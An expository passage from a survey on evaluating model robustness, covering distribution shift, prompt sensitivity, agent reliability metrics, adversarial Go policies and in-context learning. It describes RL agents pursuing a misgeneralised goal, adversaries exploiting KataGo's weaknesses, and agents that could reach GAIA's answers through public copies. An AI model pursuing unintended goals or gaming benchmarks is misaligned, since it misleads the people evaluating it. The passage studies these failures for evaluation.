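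Evaluators who lack correct labels for the new data sometimes estimate accuracy from agreement between models. When models' accuracy on the new data is linearly related to their accuracy on the original data, the rate at which pairs of models give the same answer tends to follow the same line. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), this method ranked models well on two shifted image sets, with rank correlations of 0.926 and 0.979. But *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that with spurious correlations, agreement was higher than accuracy. Models that share a shortcut probably give the same wrong answers, which would make the accuracy estimate too high.

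### Splitting a loss into its causes

When a model performs worse on changed data, its developer needs to know what to fix. The inputs may have changed, the relation between inputs and labels may have changed, or both. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) shows how to divide the drop in performance between these two changes.

Suppose some of the X-ray images are standing films of patients who can walk to the X-ray room, and the rest are bedside films of patients who cannot.

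| | Standing films | Bedside films | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share at first hospital | 80% | 20% | |
| Error at first hospital | 5% | 20% | 8% |
| Share at second hospital | 40% | 60% | |
| Error at second hospital | 10% | 35% | 25% |

The second hospital has more of the harder films, and the classifier also makes more mistakes on each kind. To separate these effects, Cai and colleagues compare the hospitals on a shared mix of inputs, giving most weight to inputs that are common at both:

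$$s(x)\propto\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the shares at the two hospitals. Here the shared mix is 64% standing films and 36% bedside films. On this mix, the error is 10.4% at the first hospital's rates and 19.0% at the second's. The 17-point loss then splits into three steps.

| Step | Change in error | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital's mix to shared mix | 8.0% to 10.4% (+2.4) | Give the harder training films more weight |
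| First hospital's error rates to second's | 10.4% to 19.0% (+8.6) | Collect new labels, or add missing information |
| Shared mix to second hospital's mix | 19.0% to 25.0% (+6.0) | Collect more films of the kinds that were rare in training |

The changed mix accounts for 8.4 points and the changed error rates for 8.6. This split depends partly on which mix is used to compare the error rates. With the first hospital's mix throughout, the changed error rates would account for 7 points, and with the second's for 11. Cai and colleagues prefer a shared mix because error rates can't be compared on inputs that occur at only one hospital. They found that other reasonable definitions of the shared mix led to much the same conclusions.

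If the evaluator sorts images only by film type, the 8.6 points also include the effects of any other differences within each type, such as a scanner with lower contrast. The evaluator can attribute them to a changed relation between images and labels only if the sorting captures everything relevant in the image. When inputs have many features, Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to predict which source an input came from, and use its uncertainty to find the inputs that both sources share.

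The researchers tested the method on census data, where they had created the shifts and so knew the right answer. A model trained in West Virginia to predict who had a job scored 70% there and 61% in Maryland. The method attributed much of the loss to a change in the relation between the model's inputs and employment. The researchers had left out education, which affects employment and differs between the states. When they added it and retrained on West Virginia alone, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

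In two other experiments, the mix of ages differed between training and testing. When the training data included nobody over 25, the drop in accuracy came mainly from unfamiliar inputs, and training on people of all ages raised accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%. When the training data included older people but too many young ones, reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. If an evaluator had reported only that both models lost accuracy, the developer would have had no reason to choose reweighting over collecting new data in the second case.

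### Models that tie on the ordinary test

Some drops in score depend on chance in training. Suppose the company trains its X-ray classifier three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. All three versions score 92% at the first hospital, so the ordinary test gives no reason to prefer any of them, but they score 84%, 75% and 66% at the second.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They repeated training while varying arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, and then tested the resulting models further. In image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, models that did equally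 well on the held-out data behaved differently on the further tests.

Underspecification means that a good solution and a bad one score equally well on the available data, so which one the developer gets depends on chance. A model can also fail because relying on the wrong clue improves its accuracy on the training set. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink with which surgeons had marked suspicious spots. The ink carried information about the doctor's judgement that was missing from the skin itself, so the most accurate model for that dataset had to use it, and retraining would produce the same fault. If accuracy on changed data varies widely between retrained models, that suggests underspecification, while a similar drop in all of them suggests a problem with the training data.

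The researchers also compared accuracy across subgroups, measured average accuracy on shifted data, and changed a single detail of an input to check whether the output changed as it should. The company could use such tests to choose the version that scores 84%, but it would then need fresh images to estimate that version's accuracy. It would also have to repeat the tests after each retraining, because a good result for one version doesn't show that the next will perform well.

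### An agent that keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal

An agent can also fail under distribution shift without losing any skill. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is its only reward. The coin was always at the right-hand end in training, but the researchers put it in random places for the test.

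The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward throughout training, and the agent had learned something close to "go right". Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. They define it as behaviour that earns little reward but fits the pursuit of some goal better than it fits an unoptimised routine. They contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

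The score alone cannot separate the two, as an invented comparison shows.

| Outcome in test levels | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the coin | 55% | 55% |
| Reaches the end without the coin | 40% | 5% |
| Dies or gets stuck | 5% | 40% |

An evaluator who counted only coins would rate agents A and B equally, but agent A needs training that teaches it to go for the coin, while agent B needs more practice at staying alive.

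The score can also overstate an agent's grasp of the task, because an agent running to the right will often hit the coin by accident. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The researchers thought the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the small difference. Langosco and colleagues calculated a similar baseline by making the coin invisible and counting how often the agent would have touched it.

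More varied training helped greatly. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin in the test. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere. Agents needed more variation in a maze. Those trained to find cheese in the top right corner kept heading there until the researchers had varied the cheese's position over quite a large area.

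Evaluators cannot always tell which goal an agent has learned. In another maze, the reward in training was a yellow line, and the test offered a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. That is a failure only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, and the training data did not distinguish that goal from seeking yellow objects. It helps to list the features that always occur together in training, test them separately, and record what the agent does as well as its score.

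### Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy

Another way to summarise robustness is worst-group accuracy, which is a system's accuracy on whichever group it handles worst. In the X-ray table with two kinds of film, worst-group accuracy at the second hospital is 65%, on bedside films, while average accuracy is 75%. Miller and colleagues used this kind of score for satellite images, rating each model by its accuracy in the region of the world where it performed worst.

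Suppose a hospital can choose between two classifiers. The first is right on 94% of standing films and 70% of bedside films. The second is steadier, at 88% and 82%. If a share $s$ of the films are bedside films, their average accuracies are $94-24s$ and $88-6s$ per cent, which are equal at $s=1/3$. The first classifier is therefore more accurate if the hospital expects 20% bedside films (89.2% against 86.8%), but the steadier one is more accurate at 60% (84.4% against 79.6%).

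Average accuracy is the right target when the future mix of groups is known and errors matter equally in every group. Worst-group accuracy suits a system that will serve many places with unknown mixes, because average accuracy cannot fall below it however the mix of those groups changes. It is also the right target when good service for one group cannot make up for bad service for another, as with a diagnostic tool that every patient has to rely on.

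The lowest group score also exposes shortcuts better than the average does. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes a test with coloured digits in three groups. Colour strongly predicts the label in two groups, but the relationship is reversed in the third. Standard methods did well on two groups and badly on the third. A model that relied entirely on colour and scored 90%, 80% and 10% on the three groups would average 60%, which could be mistaken for mediocre performance on all of them.

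The guarantee covers only the groups that the evaluator has defined, and only while accuracy within each stays the same. A classifier that does well on both kinds of film could still fail on children. Defining many small groups makes such gaps less likely but makes each group's score noisier. If a model is 90% accurate on each of ten groups and the evaluator tests 100 images from each, the lowest score will typically be about 85% by chance. With 1,000 images from each group, it will be about 88.5%. Before concluding that the model really is less accurate on the lowest-scoring group, the evaluator should test it on fresh images from that group.

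## Testing stability under rewording, repetition, faults and opponents

When a hospital replaces its scanner, the images may change in several ways at once, and a drop in a model's accuracy does not show which change caused it. Evaluators of language models and agents can often avoid this problem by keeping the tasks fixed and changing one condition at a time. They also run each version several times.

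Suppose an airline tests a customer-service agent on 100 requests, with five runs of each request under each of four conditions.

| Condition | Average success | Worst of the five runs | Requests handled correctly all five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same wording every time | 80% | 78% | 66 |
| Five different wordings | 77% | 71% | 58 |
| One tool call in five fails | 76% | 74% | 60 |
| Customer tries five tricks to get around the rules | 62% | 40% | 31 |

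The last column gives pass^5 for each condition, and the first row is the baseline for the others. *JudgeSense* (2026), a test of language models that grade other models' answers, points out that such a grader can give different verdicts even when the prompt is identical, so some of the disagreement seen after rewording would occur without it. In the airline's test, the agent fails at least once on 34 requests when they are repeated unchanged and on 42 when they are reworded, so the wording may account for the additional 8.

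Like worst-group accuracy, the lowest score across many wordings is low partly by chance. Running each wording several times reduces this effect. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urges the US standards institute to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement and to recommend reporting worst-case outcomes alongside averages.

### Large swings from formatting, and an objection to the scoring

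Early tests showed that trivial changes to a prompt could greatly affect a model's performance. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capital letters, line breaks, the punctuation after a label and the numbering of answer options. They tested LLaMA-2, Falcon and GPT-3.5 models on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with ten random formats per task.

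The median gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 accuracy points, and the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. Larger models, instruction tuning and extra solved examples did not remove the problem. Formats that suited one model often did not suit another, so the choice of format could decide which model scored higher. When either the 13- or 70-billion-weight LLaMA-2 led the other by at least 2 points in one format, there was a 14% chance that it trailed by at least 2 points in another.

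For most of these results, Sclar and colleagues counted the permitted answer with the highest probability as the model's choice, instead of asking the model to write an answer. A model that tends to begin with "The answer is" may give every permitted answer a tiny probability, and the most probable of them may not be the answer it would have written.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that rigid scoring of this kind caused much of the reported sensitivity. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights and three small commercial ones on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each. They compared rigid scoring with scoring by Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was given the question, the correct answer and the model's response and used to judge whether the two answers meant the same. To measure how consistently the templates ranked the models, they averaged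 the rank correlation between pairs of templates, where 1 means that every template ranks the models identically.

| Measure | Rigid scoring | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC (school science) | 28 points | 0.5 points |
| Agreement of rankings on ARC, four open models | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| Agreement of rankings on GPQA-Diamond, four open models | 0.15 | 0.50 |
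| Agreement of rankings on MATH (competition problems), all seven models | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The Gemma-2 result is strong evidence that scoring caused most of the swings on ARC. A judge is not always necessary, though. The rule-based scoring for MATH recognises equivalent expressions and gave rankings as stable as the judge's.

The results for GPQA-Diamond, the set of graduate-level science questions, fit the argument less well. Even with the judge, the four open models' rankings agreed only moderately across templates. Hua and colleagues report a correlation of 0.90 on this benchmark, but that includes the three commercial models, which were probably strong enough to rank above the open ones under almost any wording.

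Their human check shows that steady averages can hide changes in individual answers. People graded Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions from each multiple-choice benchmark under all 12 templates. On ARC, 86% of the questions got the same verdict under every template, but on GPQA-Diamond only 52% did. Gemma-2 got the other 48% right under some templates and wrong under others, and it was probably guessing at many of them.

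The right scoring method also depends on how people will use the model. A student can understand the answer "the second option", but a program that accepts only the letter B will reject it. A lenient judge would mark that answer correct, hiding a failure that matters to the program's owner.

### Rewording and typing errors in newer models

Reasonable changes to the instructions have little effect on newer models' scores. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) gave eight models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test with no special prompt, with an instruction to act as an expert, and with a strict answer format. The leading models scored 97% to 99% under all three, which left little room for the prompt to matter. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, the results ruled out differences of 2 points or more between prompts. The small models also showed no significant differences,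 but their scores varied too much to rule out differences of that size.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a developer's report on an open model, shows how to reduce the effect of chance in such a test. The developers ran each prompt eight times, averaged its scores, and then calculated the standard deviation between the prompts' averages. This standard deviation ranged from 0.3 to 1.9 points for three open models on four benchmarks.

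Typing errors do more harm. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tests many small changes, sorted into four groups, on six multiple-choice benchmarks. For each group, the table gives the drop in score between the original questions and those with the most harmful change, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Group of changes | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
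| Typing errors, split or merged words, extra spaces | 6.5 points | 9.3 points | 9.4 points |
| Symbols or blank lines around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

These drops are larger than a typical user would see, because each comes from the worst change in its group. Romanou and colleagues also ran each test only once, so chance contributed to the drops. GPT-5 ran at its minimum reasoning setting, which probably made it look more fragile than it is when it reasons for longer. Still, in a check of sampled questions, 99.8% of the altered versions kept all the information needed for the answer, so missing information is unlikely to explain the drops.

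The researchers also calculate how much of the variation in a model's right and wrong answers comes from the changes to the prompt, rather than from some questions being harder than others. The share was above a quarter for the two commercial models and about half for most open models. The share can be large even when the changes cause few wrong answers. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly under all ten versions of the prompt, and answers each of the other questions correctly under nine of the ten. It is right 99% of the time, but the changes account for 91% of the variation.

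It is unclear whether reasoning protects a model from typing errors. When Romanou and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step, its average drop under three harmful changes shrank only from 2.8 points to 2.4. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that keyboard errors lowered GPT-5.4's score by an average of 14.7 points in reasoning mode, more than in standard mode, although the two modes scored about the same on clean text. That study used samples of only 100 questions. The drops may differ in the stronger models released since.

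### Twelve measures of an agent's reliability

An agent acts over many steps, so an evaluator can ask whether it behaves consistently as well as whether it succeeds. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows ideas from aviation and nuclear engineering and defines twelve metrics for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The first version of the paper covered 14 models and about 500 benchmark runs. The final version covers 15 models released over 24 months, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

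They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires web searches and work with files, and 26 of the 50 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They excluded the remaining 24, in which other researchers had found errors. Each agent attempted every task five times with identical instructions and also received five paraphrases of them. In further runs, the researchers made tools fail with a probability of 20%, or changed data formats and tool names.

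#### Consistency

Outcome consistency measures whether repeated attempts at a task end the same way. If $\hat p_t$ is the success rate on task $t$, the score is the average over all $T$ tasks of

$$(2\hat p_t-1)^2$$

With five attempts at a task, the consistency score is 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four succeed and 0.04 if three do. An agent that always fails therefore gets a perfect score. The least accurate agent in the final results succeeded on 17% of tasks and scored 0.80, while one that succeeded on 50% scored 0.55.

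The metric depends more on accuracy than Rabanser and colleagues suggest. An agent with 95% average accuracy cannot score below 0.81, because $(2\times0.95-1)^2=0.81$ and success rates that vary between tasks can only raise the score. Chance also inflates the score when each task is attempted only a few times. An agent that succeeds on every task with a probability of one half should score 0, but with five attempts per task its expected score is 0.2.

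An error in the first version lowered the consistency scores by giving a zero to every task whose five attempts did not all have the same result. In Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's *New Paper*, an early summary, consistency ranged from 30% to 75%. The corrected table on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* ranges from 0.55 to 0.87, which is higher partly because it includes newer models. The team also closed three routes by which agents could reach GAIA's answers, including copies on public websites.

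Other metrics compare an agent's repeated attempts by the types of action it takes, their order, and the time and money it spends. Agents tended to choose similar actions each time but in different orders, which makes their work harder to audit.

#### Robustness

Each robustness score is a ratio of accuracies, with a ceiling of 1:

$$R=\min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy under the changed condition}}{\text{ordinary accuracy}},\,1\right)$$

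The score is a ratio, so an agent that falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.90, as does one that falls from 20% to 18%. Most agents coped well with tool failures and changed data formats. Scores for paraphrased instructions varied more, from 0.76 to 0.96. On GAIA, paraphrases caused large drops for several models, perhaps because an agent that reads a question slightly differently may begin a different web search. In τ-bench, the agent has few valid actions, which limits the effect of paraphrasing.

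#### Predictability

After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. They compare two imaginary code-review agents. Agent A always reports 70% confidence, while Agent B reports 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. If both are right 70% of the time, they score as follows:

| Metric | What it measures | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate | 1.00 | 0.88 |
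| Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures (0.5 is chance) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | One minus the average squared error of the stated confidence | 0.79 | 0.97 |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a person decide which reviews to check. Agent B is much more useful because a person can limit checking to its low-confidence reviews.

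Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. The most accurate agent overall had 80% accuracy but a discrimination score of only 0.54.

#### How far reliability rose with accuracy

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly during two years of rapid gains in accuracy. In Princeton University's final table, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, while overall reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87.

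More accurate agents tended to be more reliable. Across the 15 agents in the table, the correlation between accuracy and reliability is about 0.92, and 10 extra points of accuracy go with about 0.026 more reliability. The rise is slow partly because even the least accurate agent scores 0.69 for reliability, which leaves only 0.31 to gain. Reliability lagged behind accuracy, but by less than it appears from the raw numbers. Compared with the least accurate agent, the most accurate one is 76% closer to perfect accuracy and 52% closer to perfect reliability.

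Evidence conflicts on whether larger models are more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) compared three pairs of small OpenAI models and found that the larger one in each pair varied less between runs. The studies used different tasks and measures, so evaluators should test each model's consistency directly.

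The Princeton study used one agent design per benchmark, and it set the models' randomness to zero where possible, which may make them look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. Rabanser and colleagues also concede that reliability might stop mattering if accuracy became high enough, which they think would mean 99.9% to 99.999% for unsupervised, high-stakes work.

The overall score leaves out safety, which the researchers report separately because an average can hide rare disasters. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) likewise notes that most agent failures are harmless but some are catastrophic. If an airline's agent fails 20 times in 100, the airline would want to know how many of those failures were refusals and how many were refunds to the wrong customer.

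### When a changed exam question becomes a different task

A paraphrase should leave the task unchanged, but some alterations change it. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers" in 100 multiple-choice questions from the medical benchmark MedQA. A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 of the questions, and six models answered both versions of those 68.

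| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 points. The two models with the smallest drops were the only ones trained to reason at length. Bedi and colleagues argue that both versions require the same clinical reasoning, so a model that reasons should do equally well on both, and that a drop suggests the model relies on familiar patterns.

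That argument does not account for the different judgements the two versions require. In the original question, a model only has to judge that the right treatment is better than the others listed, while in the altered one it has to reject every remaining treatment, including a second-best one that a doctor might accept if nothing better were available. A model, or a medical student, could know enough to do the first but not the second. The clinician also did not confirm 32 of the 100 altered questions, which shows that the substitution does not always leave a clear right answer.

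No doctors answered the two versions, so nobody knows how much their scores would drop. A further control would replace a wrong option with "None of the other answers" and keep the right one. If a model chose the right treatment in that version but failed when the right treatment was missing, it would have the medical knowledge but have trouble rejecting all the other options.

Whether the drops show a lack of robustness depends on the claim under test. The altered questions fall outside the task family if the claim is that a model can pick the best of several listed treatments, but inside it if the claim is that the model can recognise when a proposed treatment is wrong. Under the second claim, Llama's 43% is a serious failure. A hospital would probably care about the second claim, because in practice no list of treatments is certain to include the right one.

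### Go programs that lost to weak players

Evaluators chose all the changes described so far in advance, whereas an opponent can keep searching until it finds a weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested such an opponent against KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. They trained a second program, the adversary, only on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary had access to the moves KataGo's neural network rated highest in any position, but not to the network's weights.

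Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a setting stronger than any human player, and 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move. Yet it was a poor Go player that lost to human amateurs. It beat KataGo by leading it into a kind of position that KataGo misjudged. Human experts learned to use the same weakness against several other superhuman programs.

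#### Defences against known attacks

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training new adversaries against each defended program.

| Defence | Result against earlier adversaries | Result against new adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Training on positions from known attacks | The program never lost to the original adversary | An adversary won up to 92% of games, after further training that used 8% of the defence's computing power |
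| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | The program won most games | An adversary won 81% of games with under 5% of the program's computing power |
| A different type of neural network | Not a defence against one specific adversary | The same general kind of attack still worked |

The defences made attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games was playing against a defended program that examined 512 positions per move, and it won less often when the program examined more. Another adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 positions per move, but training it took 26% as much computing power as training the program.

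Most of the successful attacks were variations on the original attack. People easily recognise these variations and find them no harder to defend against, but the programs did not generalise from the versions in their training to new ones. Testing against only the old adversary would have made the first defence appear to work perfectly.

Tseng and colleagues propose three ways to define robustness in such cases. A robust program could be one that avoids game-losing mistakes a human would not make, one that takes a lot of compute to train an adversary against, or one that overcomes its weaknesses when it has more time to choose a move. The second definition is the most practical for an evaluator, because every complex program probably has some weakness, and the compute needed to train a successful adversary indicates how hard that weakness is to find.

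#### Why average strength did not protect the worst case

Let $w(o)$ be a program's chance of beating opponent $o$, and let $P$ be the mix of opponents that it usually meets. Its average and worst-case strength are

$$\mathbb{E}_{o\sim P}[w(o)]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\min_o w(o)$$

If one opponent makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of $P$, losing every game to it lowers the average by at most $\varepsilon$. An opponent that never appears in $P$ has no effect on the average. KataGo learned by playing against itself, so its training games rarely included positions that neither side had a reason to create. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause of the weakness, since changing the type of network did not remove it.

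Suppose a game-playing system loses whenever it reaches a certain type of position, which arises by chance in one game in 10,000. An evaluator who watches 1,000 ordinary games has a 90% chance of never seeing it. An opponent who can create it in almost every game will nearly always win.

The worst case therefore matters most when someone gains from a failure and can keep trying, as with fraud detectors, spam filters or an agent that can issue refunds. It also matters when a single failure would do serious harm, whatever the cause. It matters much less for a Go program that helps amateurs practise, or for a classifier whose images nobody has a reason to manipulate. For those uses, average performance and tests under natural shifts are better guides.

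The Go attackers could run a private copy of the program as often as they liked, which many real attackers cannot do. A company can limit the number of attempts and watch for suspicious ones. Keeping a program private is only partial protection, because the Go attack also worked against programs that the adversary had never trained on.

Reliability scores like those from Princeton do not cover this risk, because Rabanser and colleagues deliberately left out adversaries. An airline whose agent scores 0.95 for robustness to rewording still needs to test the agent against people or programs that try to cheat it. If these attackers fail, the airline should record how much access, time and computing power they had, because a better-equipped attacker might succeed.

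## Measuring adaptation to new tasks

An airline that launches a loyalty scheme needs a customer-service agent that can learn the scheme's rules quickly. The airline cannot tell from steady scores last month whether its agent can do this. To measure adaptation, an evaluator has to record how well a system first performed the new task, how much it improved, and how many examples or how much practice it needed.

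### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who created the ARC tests described below, distinguished skill, which is how well a system does at a task, from the ability to acquire it. Chollet argued that developers can reach almost any level of skill by building in knowledge of the task or by training on enough data. A chess program that has played millions of games against itself is highly skilled, but its chess rating does not measure how quickly it would learn draughts.

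He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. Leaving out some weights, his measure is an average over tasks of

$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{prior knowledge}+\text{experience}}$$

Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system's experience prepared it for. Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 100 hands and the other after 10,000. If the first program's developers had built in a strategy for a very similar game, it may not be the more efficient learner, because it started with more prior knowledge.

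Chollet's formal definitions depend on the length of the shortest computer program that can do a given job, and no general method exists for finding that length. Practical tests instead limit the prior knowledge that can help. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes tasks that rely only on "core knowledge", such as the fact that objects persist and can collide, and that avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols. This makes comparison with people fairer, but an evaluator who counts the examples a language model receives during a test still cannot subtract what the model learned in pretraining.

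### Learning curves

A hospital could compare two X-ray classifiers by retraining each on increasing numbers of local images and measuring its accuracy on other local images.

| Local images used for retraining | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 50% |
| 10 | 80% | 68% |
| 20 | 83% | 77% |
| 50 | 88% | 88% |
| 200 | 90% | 90% |

If the hospital tested only after 50 images, the two would look identical. If it compared only the gains, B would look better, with 38 points to A's 13, although B is never more accurate than A in the table.

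A curve with three numbers describes each classifier better:

$$\text{accuracy}(n)=c-(c-s)\,2^{-n/h}$$

Here $s$ is the starting accuracy, $c$ is the ceiling, and $h$ is the number of images needed to halve the remaining distance to the ceiling. A and B both have a ceiling of 90%. A starts at 75% and halves the distance every 17 images, while B starts at 50% and halves it every 12. Real learning curves are less regular, and the ceiling is uncertain unless the evaluator keeps adding images until accuracy stops rising.

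A is the better choice for a hospital with only ten labelled images. The choice is harder for a developer who plans to sell the classifier to many hospitals. A may have started higher because its training data included a similar hospital. At a third hospital that resembles neither classifier's training data, both might start at 50%. If their learning rates and ceiling stayed the same, A would reach about 72% after 20 images and B about 77%.

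The slope can mislead too. A language model's score often jumps after the first example because the example shows what form the answer should take. That gain is better described as elicitation than as learning. The evaluator can check for this by stating the answer format clearly in the prompt without examples. Each point on the curve should also be an average over several random sets of examples, since a single set may be unusually helpful.

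Performance on a new task can be plotted against the number of examples, the number of actions or the computing cost. The number of actions is often more informative than the number of examples for an agent that learns by trial and error, while a buyer may care most about computing cost. The choice of axis can change which system looks more efficient.

### Recognising a task or learning it

A prompt might contain several film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by an unlabelled review. A language model's pretraining data probably included thousands of such reviews, so the model can recognise the task from the examples and answer from what it already knows, without learning anything from the labels. Evaluators change the labels to separate recognising a task from learning it from the prompt.

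| Labels in the examples | Right answer | A model that only recognises the task | A model that learns the labels from the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Usual label | High accuracy | High accuracy |
| Random | Usual label | High accuracy | About chance |
| Reversed, so good reviews are "negative" | Reversed label | Far below chance | High accuracy |
| Arbitrary, so good reviews are "7" and bad ones "3" | Arbitrary label | About chance | High accuracy |

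Reversed labels are the hardest test, because the model must go against the ordinary meaning of the words. A model that succeeds with arbitrary labels but fails with reversed ones can learn a new mapping but has trouble overriding an old one.

In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) tested models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families on 16 classification datasets with random and arbitrary labels. Recognition alone gave useful accuracy, but that accuracy improved little with larger models or more examples. The ability to learn a new mapping appeared as models grew and kept improving with more examples. These findings are now mainly of historical interest because the models are several generations old. The method is still useful, as is the warning that a flat curve with high accuracy may reflect recognition.

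In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, Adrian de Wynter (2025) argued that in-context learning counts as learning in the mathematical sense. He then ran a large set of experiments that controlled for memorisation, changes in the distribution of examples, and the style and wording of prompts. Models learned from the examples, but their accuracy varied widely between formally similar tasks. As the number of examples grew, accuracy depended less on the choice of model and the style of the prompt. Comparing two models at five examples may therefore show differences that would disappear at a hundred, which is another reason to plot the whole curve.

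De Wynter concluded that in-context learning has limited ability to generalise to unseen tasks. The evidence supports this conclusion for the models he tested, but extending it to language models in general is hard to reconcile with the later ARC-AGI-3 results.

### Functions outside the training range

Researchers can remove the doubt about pretraining by training a small model only to learn from examples. In *SSA*, Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025) trained transformers (the usual design for language models) from scratch on straight-line functions, $f(x)=ax+b$. Each input listed several values of $x$ with the matching $f(x)$, and the model had to predict $f(x)$ for a new $x$. The researchers drew $a$, $b$ and the values of $x$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

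Even small models had almost no error on new functions from the same source. When the standard deviation of $a$ and $b$ rose above 2, every model made systematic errors, although the functions were still straight lines. A single large input could also spoil the predictions for a whole sequence. For the function $f(x)=x$ and the inputs 100, −1.09, 0.78, 0.26 and 0.42, one model predicted −1.21, −0.28, 2.15, 0.96 and 0.65.

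Naim and colleagues traced much of the problem to softmax, the function that decides how much attention a transformer gives to each part of its input. Softmax turns a list of scores into weights that add up to 1. If one score exceeds each of the other $n-1$ by at least $\delta$, its weight is at least

$$\frac{1}{1+(n-1)e^{-\delta}}$$

With 40 items, a lead of 4 guarantees only 58% of the weight, but a lead of 8 guarantees almost 99%. In these models, a large number tended to produce a large score, so the models ignored nearly everything else. The same happened in a second task, where the models had to say whether every number in a list was positive. They could classify each number correctly on its own, so they had the necessary information but failed to combine it. Replacing softmax with a function that grows more slowly improved the results considerably.

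This is good evidence about the cause in small transformers. Naim and colleagues also claim that the failure does not depend on scale, but their results only partly support this. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights handled unusually large numbers better than the version with 8 billion, though it still failed on longer lists. Commercial models also usually split numbers into tokens, so a larger number need not produce a larger internal value. An evaluator should test larger values and longer lists separately, because a model may handle one and fail on the other.

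### Learning from the input or by changing the weights

A company can teach a language model its refund rules by putting them in every prompt or by fine-tuning the model on them. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning*. They wrote datasets of invented facts, with nonsense words in place of familiar ones, so that the model could not have learned the answers in pretraining. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either in its prompt or through fine-tuning.

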